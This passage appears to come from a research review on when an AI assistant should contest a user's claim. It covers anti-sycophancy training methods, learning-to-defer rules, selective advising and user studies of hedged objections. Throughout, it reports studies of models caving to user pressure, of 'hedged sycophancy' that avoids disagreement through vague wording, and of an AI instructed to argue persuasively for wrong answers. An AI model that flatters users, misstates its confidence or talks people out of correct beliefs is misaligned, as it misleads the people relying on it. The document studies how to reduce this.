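1. The model answers a question, and AFICE estimates its confidence. A small network predicts from the model's hidden states how much its answers would vary, and AFICE adjusts the result according to how probable this answer is compared with other samples.
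2. A simulated user argues for a different answer. The user is wrong if the model was right, and right if the model was wrong.
3. AFICE prepares five replies, ranging from keeping the original view to fully agreeing with the user. If the confidence is in the top third of all cases, the three firmest replies count as better than the other two. In the bottom third, the three most yielding replies count as better, and in the middle third, the three moderate ones do.
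4. The model trains on these preferences with DPO.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained model on conversations where it had started with a right answer and on others where it had started with a wrong answer, then averaged its final accuracy over the two. A model that always held its answer would score 50%, as would one that always conceded to the user. Llama 3 8B rose from 50% to 75% on logic problems, from 51% to 71% on common-sense questions and from 58% to 65% on maths. AFICE therefore taught the model to tell the two situations apart to some extent, rather than just making it firmer.

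The cut-offs between the thirds don't depend on the consequences of wrongly yielding or resisting, or on how often the model is right. A model that got 95% of questions right would still learn to favour yielding on its least confident third, where most of its answers might be correct. Because the preferences come from confidence alone, AFICE also rewards a confidently mistaken model for resisting a user who is right.

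*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a method that trains the model to reason through a challenge before replying. SMART first runs a tree search, which tries several possible next steps of reasoning and continues from the promising ones. The search tries more alternatives where the model is unsure what to write next. Each step is rewarded for how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer, and the complete chain is rewarded again if its final answer is right. The model then learns from these chains by reinforcement learning. SMART uses uncertainty to guide the search during training, but does not set a confidence level above which the model should object.

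Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the training had made the models reject valid corrections. For 1,000 questions that a model had first got wrong, a user suggested the correct answer but admitted to being unsure. The table compares the results of this over-correction test with the model's accuracy when a user's message contained a false claim.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy despite a false claim | Valid corrections accepted |
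|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

Plain anti-sycophancy fine-tuning produced the lowest rate of accepting corrections in all three models tested, at 27.4% for Mistral 7B, 35.2% for Llama 2 and 46.7% for Qwen2.5. With SMART, the rates were between 64.8% and 79.6%. SMART did best on both measures for Qwen2.5, where accuracy despite a false claim was close to the original model's 56.7% without one. All three models are small and old by current standards. The user offered no evidence in the over-correction test, so the test shows little about how the models respond to arguments.

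### Why resisting pressure can weaken updating

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, test whether models change their answers only when they should. When a model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. When the first answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the correct one. A good model would rarely change its answer in the first case and usually change it in the second.

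The researchers used DPO to train four small open models. They trained one version only to resist pressure and another to accept evidence as well. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Yielding" is how often it gave up right answers under pressure, and "updating" is how often it corrected wrong ones after reading the note.

| Questions | Resist pressure only: yielding | Resist pressure only: updating | Both: yielding | Both: updating |
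|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On fact-checking, training the model to resist pressure reduced justified corrections by more percentage points than unjustified ones. When the same note appeared as the user's own opinion, updating fell by 48.9 points instead of 53.7. On obscure facts, however, both behaviours improved, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both behaviours together removed most of the damage for this model, though it made yielding more common on algebra. It was less successful for Qwen3 8B, which yielded least to begin with and still showed some form of trade-off on three of the four sets.

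Ma, Zou and colleagues suggest that caving to pressure and updating on evidence depend on the same parts of the model. When they tested common misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were the same, depending on the model. The average change in hidden states caused by pressure also pointed in much the same direction as the change caused by evidence. These results agree with Lee's steering experiments, where preventing caving also prevented most corrections.

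The similarity in direction is weaker evidence than the shared neurons. The researchers measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so some of the similarity may come from simply receiving a reply. When they removed the shared part of the two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose from 5 to 10 out of 36. This suggests that updating and yielding can be partly separated, but the researchers don't yet have a dependable way to do it.

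The evidence in these tests was always true and supported the correct answer, so a model that accepted every reference note would appear to update perfectly. Training data for an assistant would also need misleading and irrelevant notes, so that the model learned to evaluate evidence instead of updating whenever it received any.

### Combining stakes with a user's claim

None of these studies directly tests whether a model adjusts its objections to a user according to the stakes. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues train only the probability. He and colleagues and Yamin and colleagues vary the stakes, but their models have no user to contradict. The studies of AFICE, SMART and anti-pressure training include a user who disagrees but treat every mistake as equally serious.

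A direct test could put the same claim in conversations with different stakes. For example, a nurse preparing a patient's medicine and a novelist writing a hospital scene could state the same dose, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. The model would state the probability that the dose is wrong and then reply. If the two users are equally reliable, this probability should be the same for both, but the model should object to the nurse at a much lower probability than to the novelist. To train this behaviour, a developer could combine the Brier score for the stated probability with the adapted score for objections. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest keeping whole kinds of stakes, such as legal or financial ones, out of training, because a model can do well on familiar stakes without learning the general rule.

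## Learning from data when to contest a person's judgment

Methods such as AFICE train a model to disagree according to its own confidence, regardless of how often the user is right. In learning to defer, by contrast, a system learns from its own and a person's past decisions which of them should judge each new case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced this method for settings such as medical diagnosis and bail decisions, where a program can either answer or pass the case to a doctor or judge.

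Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty in Chow's rule with the loss from the person's own decision on the case. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer but does badly on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor does even worse on them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. The two methods are equivalent only if the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

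Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, divide the system into a classifier h, which gives an answer, and a rejector r, which decides who answers. For a case x with right answer y, where the person would answer m, the joint loss is:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbf 1[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbf 1[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbf 1[m\neq y]\;\mathbf 1[r(x)=1]\bigr]$$

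The first term counts the classifier's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases handed over to them. The loss is lowest when the rejector hands over exactly the cases where the person is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

If a model is 70% likely to be right about a case and the person is 80% likely, the model should defer, because over 100 such cases the person would make 20 errors and the model 30. If the numbers are reversed, the model should decide the case itself, and if the person has already given a different answer, it should contest that answer.

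It is hard to train a system on a count of errors, because small changes to the model usually leave the count unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag instead add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it with this loss:

$$-\log P(\text{right answer})\;-\;\mathbf 1[m=y]\,\log P(\text{defer})$$

Every case raises the probability the model gives to the right answer, and the cases that the person got right also raise the probability of "defer". Minimising this loss provably leads to the best possible decisions, given enough data and a flexible enough model. In the example above, the model would give its best answer a probability of 0.7/1.8, or 39%, and "defer" a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so it defers. With the numbers reversed, the probabilities are 47% and 41%, and the model answers.

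Training the classifier and the rejector together helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything, because it can then specialise in the cases that the person gets wrong. A public assistant shouldn't specialise in this way, since it can't be weak on drug doses just because some of its users are pharmacists. Its developer can instead estimate the assistant's accuracy and the user's accuracy separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag note that this also leads to the right decisions if the models are flexible enough.

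### From deferring to objecting

On a question with two possible answers, the deferral rule is the same as the objection rule with a threshold of 50%, because the probability that a user who disagrees with the model is wrong passes 50% exactly when the model is more likely than the user to be right. With the 70% and 80% above, this probability is 37%, as it was for the traveller to Bali. With the numbers reversed, it is 63%. If the claim is about a drug dose and the threshold is 5%, the assistant should object in both cases.

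Learning to defer differs from challenging a user's claim mainly in who decides. In learning to defer, the system chooses between the model's answer and the person's. After an objection, the user still decides, so the objection is useful only if she accepts it when she is wrong and resists it when she is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses this combination as appropriate reliance.

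Her response can change the threshold a great deal. Take the nurse for whom a wrong dose does 19 units of harm and a needless check costs 1. The threshold of 5% assumed that an objection would always lead her to the right dose. Suppose instead that she corrects a wrong dose with probability $a_w$ and swaps a right dose for an equally harmful wrong one with probability $a_r$. Then $C_{\text{missed}} = 19a_w$ and $C_{\text{false}} = 1 + 19a_r$, which gives these thresholds:

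| Corrects a wrong dose after an objection | Abandons a right dose after an objection | p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% |

A nurse who checks the patient's chart might be in the first or second row. In the third row, she is as likely to follow a bad objection as a good one, and the assistant should object only if her dose is more likely wrong than right. The same suspicion can therefore be worth mentioning to someone who can check it and harmful to mention to someone who can't. (The wording of an objection also affects whether users accept it.)

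### Advice only when it is likely to help

Selective advising applies this idea to advice that a person is free to reject. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested it with 1,096 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. A risk-assessment algorithm also estimated this chance. After each first answer, a separate program, the advising policy, determined whether to show the participant the algorithm's estimate, and participants who saw it could revise their answer.

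Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 predictions that 250 other people had made. The policy learned to predict whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the person's, given both estimates and the description of the defendant. In the experiment, they randomly assigned participants to this policy or to one of four alternatives. The quadratic score is one minus the squared error, and the linear score is one minus the error.

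| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Quadratic score | Linear score | Advice followed exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.755 | 0.578 | 68% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 | 74% |
| Only when it was in fact closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.653 | 72% |

The policy gave advice on 37% of the predictions, and participants did better with it than with constant advice. Its decision whether to advise was correct 74% of the time. The last row, which required knowing the outcome, shows how much a better policy could still improve the results.

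How much selective advice helped depends on the score. On the quadratic score, constant advice gained 0.051 over no advice, and the learned policy added another 0.011. On the linear score, constant advice gained 0.018 and the policy added 0.044. The quadratic score is the better measure because, like the Brier score, it rewards honest probabilities. The linear score favours extreme estimates, and participants who always saw the algorithm's figure almost stopped estimating a risk of zero, which may explain part of the policy's larger gain on that score. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80 on the quadratic score, slightly better than people advised under the learned policy.

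Selective advice also led to more missed risks. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as a prediction of high risk. With selective advice, participants wrongly rated 23% of compliant defendants as high risk, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42%. About a third of the defendants broke them, so for every 1,000 defendants, selective advice produced roughly 100 fewer false alarms and 30 more misses. If a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, constant advice was better.

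The policy had learned only which estimate was closer to the truth, so its training didn't penalize a miss more than a false alarm. A developer who trains an assistant to object only when it is probably right could create the same problem with drug doses. The training should account for the harm each kind of error does.

The last column of the table suggests that people pay more attention to advice when it is rare. Among participants who received advice at random times, those who got it less often followed it more, though the correlation was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. They caution that other differences between the groups could also explain why people followed constant advice so much less. The participants were laypeople making one kind of prediction, so experts might respond differently.

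### Predicting whether the person will accept advice

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) describes a framework that predicts whether a person will accept advice, which Noti and Chen's policy did not do. The framework also accounts for the time and effort she spends considering advice that contradicts her judgment. It starts with a practice period in which she makes decisions, states her confidence, and accepts or rejects advice. A program uses these records to estimate how likely she is to accept contradictory advice on a new case. People who are more confident in their own decision generally accept such advice less often.

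Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, develop this into the following objective:

$$\mathcal L=\hat p(a)\,V(y,\hat y)+\bigl(1-\hat p(a)\bigr)\,V(y,h)+\alpha\,\mathbf 1[\hat y\neq h]$$

Here $h$ is the person's decision, $\hat y$ is the advice, $y$ is the right answer, and $\hat p(a)$ is the estimated probability that she accepts the advice. $V$ is the harm from the final decision, and $\alpha$ is the added loss from having to consider contradictory advice. The total loss is the harm if she accepts the advice, weighted by the probability that she does, plus the harm if she keeps her own decision, weighted by the probability that she does, plus $\alpha$. The adviser speaks only if speaking lowers the expected loss.

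For a yes-or-no decision that has probability p of being wrong, the condition for objecting becomes:

$$p>\frac{V_{\text{false}}+\alpha/\hat p(a)}{V_{\text{false}}+V_{\text{missed}}}$$

$V_{\text{false}}$ is the harm of talking her out of a right decision, and $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the harm of leaving a wrong one in place. This threshold resembles the earlier one, where k stood for the attention each objection takes, except that k is now divided by the chance that she accepts. Someone who accepts one objection in ten has to consider ten for each one that changes her mind. If both harms are 1 and α is 0.05, the threshold is 55% for someone who accepts half of all objections and 75% for someone who accepts a tenth.

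The 2022 system withheld any advice that the person was less than 50% likely to accept. Because confident people accept less advice, an assistant with this cut-off would tend to stay silent with the most confident users, including those who were wrong. This silence would look like sycophancy even though the developer had never rewarded agreement.

The 2024 rule has no such cut-off. Suppose a nurse's dose is 90% likely to be wrong, and considering an objection takes her 1 unit of effort. A wrong final dose does 19 units of harm, whether she kept a wrong dose or changed a correct one. If she accepts a tenth of objections, speaking prevents an average of 0.1 × (0.9 × 19 − 0.1 × 19) = 1.52 units of harm, which exceeds the effort, so the assistant should object. If she accepts a twentieth, speaking prevents 0.76 units, so under the rule the assistant should stay silent. Silence could be a serious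 mistake if the assistant has underestimated how often she accepts objections.

Neither version lets acceptance depend on whether the advice is right. The 2024 estimate uses the confidence of the person and the adviser, so at given levels of confidence it treats the person as equally likely to accept good and bad advice. The threshold therefore can't fall below 50% when the two harms are equal. That is much too high for a nurse who can check a chart, whose threshold in the table above is 14.5%. A better estimate would predict separately how often users accept correct objections and how often they accept false ones.

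Wolczynski and colleagues tested their frameworks by combining real datasets with simulated people. Their system, TeamRules, gives advice as readable if-then rules. In the 2024 study, it improved decisions more than other advisers did, or at least avoided making them worse. It also worked when its estimates of whether people would accept its advice were imperfect. But the simulated people did not check the advice or learn from it as real users might, so Noti and Chen's experiment is stronger evidence that selective advice helps.

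### Whether one confidence number is enough

The simplest approach is to base every objection on the model's confidence alone. Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, study a similar decision between two language models. A small model answers first, and the system calls a larger one if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. They prove that a threshold is the best way to use the confidence score under two main assumptions: the small model's errors don't become more common as its confidence rises, and the larger model's error rate doesn't depend on the small model's confidence. For classification, the best policy may need a different threshold for each class the small model predicts.

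The proof compares only policies whose inputs are the small model's score and, in classification, its predicted class. A policy with more information might do better, so the result does not show that confidence is enough for the decision.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares the confidence rule with the best possible rule. The best rule calls the second model when that model's chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for the call. The first model's confidence is enough if cases with lower confidence always have a larger difference between the two models' chances of being right. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally accurate on every case. The confidence rule can fail when the second model is a specialist, the labels contain many errors, or the data change after training.

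Users are often specialists. Suppose a pharmacist makes one claim about a drug and another about tax, each on a question with two possible answers. Before considering her expertise, the assistant is 60% confident that she is wrong in both cases. If she is right about drugs 95% of the time and about tax 50% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the chance that she is wrong is about 7% for the drug claim and 60% for the tax claim. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant should contest only the tax claim, even though its own confidence was the same for both.

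Low confidence is also a poor reason to defer if the other party is worse. In one of Charalampakos and colleagues' translation tests, the larger model's translations scored 0.32 for similarity to the reference text, while the small model's scored 0.62. Their policy therefore kept the small model's translations instead of sending the doubtful cases to the larger model.

An assistant can decide whether to object from p alone if the losses from a wrong objection and a missed one are fixed, because the evidence then affects the expected losses of objecting and staying silent only through p. The model's confidence in its own answer is not enough. If users respond differently to objections, the assistant also needs to know how likely this user is to accept a correct objection and to be misled by a false one.

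### Applying these methods to a general assistant

Some recent work trains language models on when to speak. *SHANKS* (2025) presents a spoken assistant that listens as a user works through a problem aloud. In one part of the training, the user's solution is correct and the model stays silent until the end. In the other, the model interrupts at the first mistake and explains what is wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains models to choose between intervening and staying silent, and measures how often they intervene when they shouldn't and fail to when they should, which are close to false and missed objections. The SHANKS examples depend on whether the user has made a mistake, but not on how much it matters or whether the user would have noticed it a moment later.

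A general assistant also lacks most of the data that learning to defer requires. It usually has no record of how often a particular user is right. To tell a user who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time, it would need about 70 checked claims on the same subject, which few users will ever provide. Even with that many, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

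Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. This gives the assistant a reasonable starting estimate for a new user, but it can be unfair. If the assistant learns that people who write in a certain dialect are wrong more often, it may challenge an expert who writes that way on claims it would accept from someone else. A developer would need to check how often the assistant wrongly objects to different groups of users.

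A person's accuracy can also change. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods assume it is fixed, although people get tired and their biases vary. Their system considers the person's recent successes and failures before deciding whether to defer, and it adapted better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. But a chatbot rarely finds out whether a user's last claim was right. The next claim may also be about a different subject, and a user's accuracy on tax is weak evidence of her accuracy on drugs.

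Open-ended claims are difficult for a different reason: the developer needs some way to judge whether a free-text answer is right. Mozannar and Sontag's method chooses from a fixed list of answers, so a program can easily check whether the person was right. Charalampakos and colleagues count an answer as correct if a numerical comparison rates its meaning as similar enough to that of the reference answer. That may be adequate for translation, but two sentences that differ only in giving a dose as 5 mg or 50 mg could score as almost identical. To produce training data for objections, someone would need to check the disputed fact itself.

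An assistant's own conversations are biased evidence about when objecting helps, because they show how users responded to the objections it made but not how they would have responded to the ones it withheld. When it stays silent, the developer may never learn that the claim was wrong. Noti and Chen avoided part of this problem by giving some participants advice at random times. Similarly, for low-stakes claims near the threshold, a developer could have the assistant voice a random half of its objections, then check all the claims and compare what users ended up believing between the two groups.

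## How users respond to hedged objections

A hedged objection is worded to show that the assistant is unsure. It is meant to convey p, the probability that the claim is wrong, so that the user can respond in proportion. A nurse who reads "that dose is probably fine, but there's a small chance it's the adult figure" should check the patient's chart. If she reads "that is almost certainly ten times too high", she should assume she has made a mistake until the chart shows otherwise.

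A hedge that prompts users to check makes false objections less harmful, because users who check are less likely to give up a correct claim. The objection threshold for the nurse's dose was 14.5% if she usually checked the chart, but 52.5% if she was as likely to follow a false objection as a correct one.

If an assistant words 100 doubts the same way and 15 of them are justified, a user can't tell from the wording which 15 they are. The hedge therefore has to prompt the user to check the claim.

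### Hedged answers and hedged objections

Most experiments on hedging concern answers to questions that people could not answer themselves. Someone who distrusts a hedged answer still needs an answer, so she has a reason to look it up, whereas someone who distrusts a hedged objection can go back to her original belief. Results about hedged answers may therefore make hedged objections look more useful than they are.

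*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which people answered yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI search engine that was right half the time. When half of its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", participants got about 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% when it never hedged. The hedges were added to answers at random, so they didn't indicate which ones were wrong. They probably helped by making people check elsewhere, since participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. But people who had no AI did just as well, at 74%.

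Hedges can be more useful when they reflect what the model knows. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' explanations of their answers and judged how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by current standards. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers call the difference between people's confidence and the model's own confidence the calibration gap, and the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones the discrimination gap.

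Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations in three lengths and with low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If an assistant writes three paragraphs about a weak suspicion, the length may therefore make users more confident in it despite the hedge. The multiple-choice questions were too hard for most participants to answer alone, so they seldom had a firm belief for the model to contradict.

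### Hedges on the wrong cases

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), the AI's hedges concern its own moves in a puzzle. A person who can see the finished pattern describes a piece, and the AI, which can see the pieces, picks one and places it. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these games and asked whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one of five versions, so each version had only about 42 viewers.

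| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

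The third version required the researchers to know which moves were wrong. On the 36 wrong moves that they hedged, acceptance fell from 59% with the description alone to 34%. People who saw these hedges could tell right moves from wrong ones about as well as people who could see the board.

The fourth version is closer to what a real assistant could do. It added the same hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was above a fixed level. It hedged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Acceptance of those 29 fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of the 13 correct moves it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. Thirteen moves are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers report no significance test for that drop.

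The hit rate of 69% was only slightly better than hedging at random would have achieved, because about 64% of the moves in the study were wrong to begin with. The AUROC of the model's confidence on these moves was 0.5, no better than chance. The experiment therefore tested hedges with almost no information behind them, and it doesn't show what a moderately good confidence estimate would achieve.

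The random hedges in the medical experiment did no such damage overall. One likely reason is that those participants could search the web, while people judging the puzzle had only the AI's message. The puzzle participants could say they would ask the AI for an explanation, but they never got a reply.

Hedging a correct objection is a mistake because it gives the user a reason to keep her wrong claim. If an assistant's confidence doesn't distinguish good objections from bad ones, its hedging will weaken both.

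Even without a hedge, the description of the piece cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of correct ones unchanged, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. An objection that names the disputed fact can help in the same way. A traveller to Bali who reads "Indonesia may require six months' validity on arrival" can compare that with the official rules, while "you may want to double-check your documents" includes no specific claim to check.

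### When the user already holds a belief

The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest to testing hedged objections. Its 304 participants rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read an AI reply, then rated the same claims and opinions again. The replies were hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly"). They contradicted the participant's first view in about 37% of the factual cases and half of the opinion cases.

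| Tone of the reply | Average move towards the AI's view | Cases where the participant moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | 17.6% |
| Assertive | 13.2 points | 17.5% |

The last figure comes from the paper's counts because the 45.1% given in its text doesn't match them. Compared with the hedged tone, only the neutral tone made people significantly more likely to reverse their view completely. The assertive tone moved their ratings but didn't reliably change which side they were on.

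The hedge weakened the message. People moved about a third less than they did after a neutral reply, but more of them moved away from the AI's view. Some of those moves may have been sensible. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim has some reason to become less sure if the AI supports it with "I'm not sure, but yes". But if someone moves away from the AI's view after a hedged contradiction, the objection has strengthened the user's original belief.

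The experiment can't show whether people use hedges to separate good objections from bad ones. On factual claims the AI was always right, so a hedge could only delay people in reaching the correct answer. The researchers also assigned the tone regardless of how sure the model was, and the averages combine cases where the AI contradicted people with cases where it agreed with them.

People with strong initial views changed them less, and tone made less difference to them, so careful wording may have little effect on the users who are most confident in a mistaken claim. Replies with more facts, statistics and citations produced more reversals, with no sign that this depended on tone, so an assistant can admit doubt and still give its evidence. Participants misread which side the AI was on in about 10% of cases, but hedging did not noticeably raise that rate.

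*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often students abandoned correct answers when an assistant objected without being told to hedge. In the third of its four experiments, 420 undergraduates answered two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. The researchers then picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. GPT-4.5, instructed to be as persuasive as possible, argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation of up to five minutes, 42% of students switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% when the assistant only displayed a line naming that answer as correct.

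Before this, each student had discussed four other questions with the same assistant. Students who learned the right answer after each question gave in 67% of the time to an assistant that had always been right, and 21% of the time to one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Users who never find out whether earlier objections were right therefore can't be relied on to discount an assistant that makes bad ones.

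The earlier questions also give a rough estimate of how often people accept good and bad objections. Among students who received no feedback, the assistant won over 81% of those who had been wrong and 48% of those who had been right. With the single line, the figures were 25% and 32%. Putting them into the formula for the nurse's dose gives these thresholds:

| Form of the objection | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | p* for the drug dose |
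|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 40% |
| One unexplained line | 25% | 32% | 60% |

If users behaved like these students, an assistant should question a dose only when the dose is at least 40% likely to be wrong, even though a missed error does 19 times as much harm as a needless check. The true threshold should be much lower, because a real nurse can look at the chart and an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to win the argument. The second row shows that a brief, unexplained objection persuaded people no more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so an objection needs to include a reason.

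People may also be worse at resisting bad objections from an AI than from another person. In the fourth experiment, people agreed with GPT-5 on the last question 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%. The smaller drop for GPT-5 could be chance, but it still persuaded more people of the false answer than human advisers did.

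Jones and colleagues did not vary how sure the assistant sounded, so their results can't show how many of the 42% would have kept their answer if it had said it was unsure. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that some would have. Direct evidence on hedged objections therefore comes from only one experiment, and its factual objections were always right. A better test would include right and wrong claims from users, word each objection to match a tested probability, and let people look things up before deciding. It could then measure how often they check and how often they change their minds.

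### Words or numbers

An assistant can hedge an objection with a phrase, such as "that might be wrong", or a number, such as "there's about a 30% chance that's wrong". Phrases sound more natural, and people broadly agree on how to rank them by confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people put numbers on 14 expressions of uncertainty in statements they couldn't verify, and as a group they gave higher numbers to more confident expressions. But a user who has to weigh a possible mistake against the harm it would do needs to know how likely the mistake is, and a phrase's rank alone doesn't tell her that.

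Small changes of wording can also have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer introduced by each of many phrases:

| Introduction | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the order of "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" means little. The gap between 4% and 52% is far too large to be due to the small samples. Phrases that openly admit doubt mostly scored below 10%, so a phrase that conveys moderate suspicion is hard to find. A low score for a hedged answer is harmless if people look up the answer instead, but an objection that nobody relies on may just leave the mistake in place.

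*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models rank expressions of probability in the usual order but assign them higher probabilities than people typically do. Suppose a model takes "unlikely" to mean 25% and a user takes it to mean 15%. If the model estimates a 25% chance of an error and calls it "unlikely, but worth checking", the user will think the chance is 15%, and the warning will seem weaker than intended. Most of the models translated consistently between words and numbers, but a few did no better than chance. "Possible" varied the most, which makes "it's possible that's wrong" a poor choice for an objection.

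When an assistant states its confidence as a number, users can learn to correct for an assistant that is always overconfident or underconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. The participants did this for 50 rounds and were told after each one whether they had judged correctly. With the overconfident AI, the best policy was to believe it only when its stated confidence was above 75%.

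| The AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low confidence meant it was usually right | 42% | 69% |

People adjusted well to confidence that was consistently too high or too low, but 44% of those who saw reversed confidence never learned the pattern. The scores were also far more informative than most models' confidence scores, since someone who used them perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Participants got immediate feedback 50 times on a single kind of task. Someone who asks a chatbot about visas one day and drug doses another gets almost no feedback, and the assistant may be overconfident about one topic and underconfident about the other.

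Numbers are still the better choice where stakes vary, if the assistant has a tested estimate. A traveller can weigh a 10% chance of being turned away at the airport against spending five minutes checking a government website. Developers can also check the calibration of stated numbers directly. But a figure the model makes up while writing its reply, such as 12%, looks far more exact than it is.

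When the estimate is rough, the assistant can word it loosely, as in "There's perhaps a one-in-five chance that this is wrong. Some countries require six months' validity on a passport, and you can check the immigration website." None of these experiments compares a number with a phrase in the same objection, so the preference for numbers is based more on argument than on data.

### Hedges that avoid disagreeing

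A model can also hedge when it has little doubt, because a vague reply is less likely to annoy the user. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) call this hedged sycophancy, which they define as avoiding explicit disagreement through cautious or ambiguous phrasing. In their example, a manager says that working late every night is the only real way to prove commitment, and a user who is burning out as a result asks whether the manager is right. The sycophantic reply says there is "some truth" in the idea, mentions successful leaders who share it, and suggests a middle ground.

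Beacon contains 420 prompts, each with one reply that reasons soundly and one that panders to the user, and the model has to choose between them. This prevents the model from giving a vague answer, but choosing between two finished replies is different from writing one. The definition also describes only the wording, so a model that was uncertain whether the manager was right could give the same answer.

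Another of Beacon's examples is closer to the objection rule, although Pandey and colleagues class it as a preference for polished writing. A user has heard that people use only 10% of their brains and asks whether this is true. The reply describes the myth as "often seen as an oversimplification" but still pointing to untapped potential. The claim is false, and if the model is confident of that, such mild wording misrepresents its confidence.

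A developer can compare a reply's wording with the model's own estimate to tell evasion from honest doubt. Suppose a model, asked about the 10% claim in a fresh conversation, gives it a 97% chance of being false. If users are right about such claims 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the model's, Bayes' rule lowers this to 89% when a user believes the claim. The reply should still say the claim is very probably wrong. If the fresh estimate had been 55%, the same user would more likely be right than wrong, and a strong hedge would be honest.

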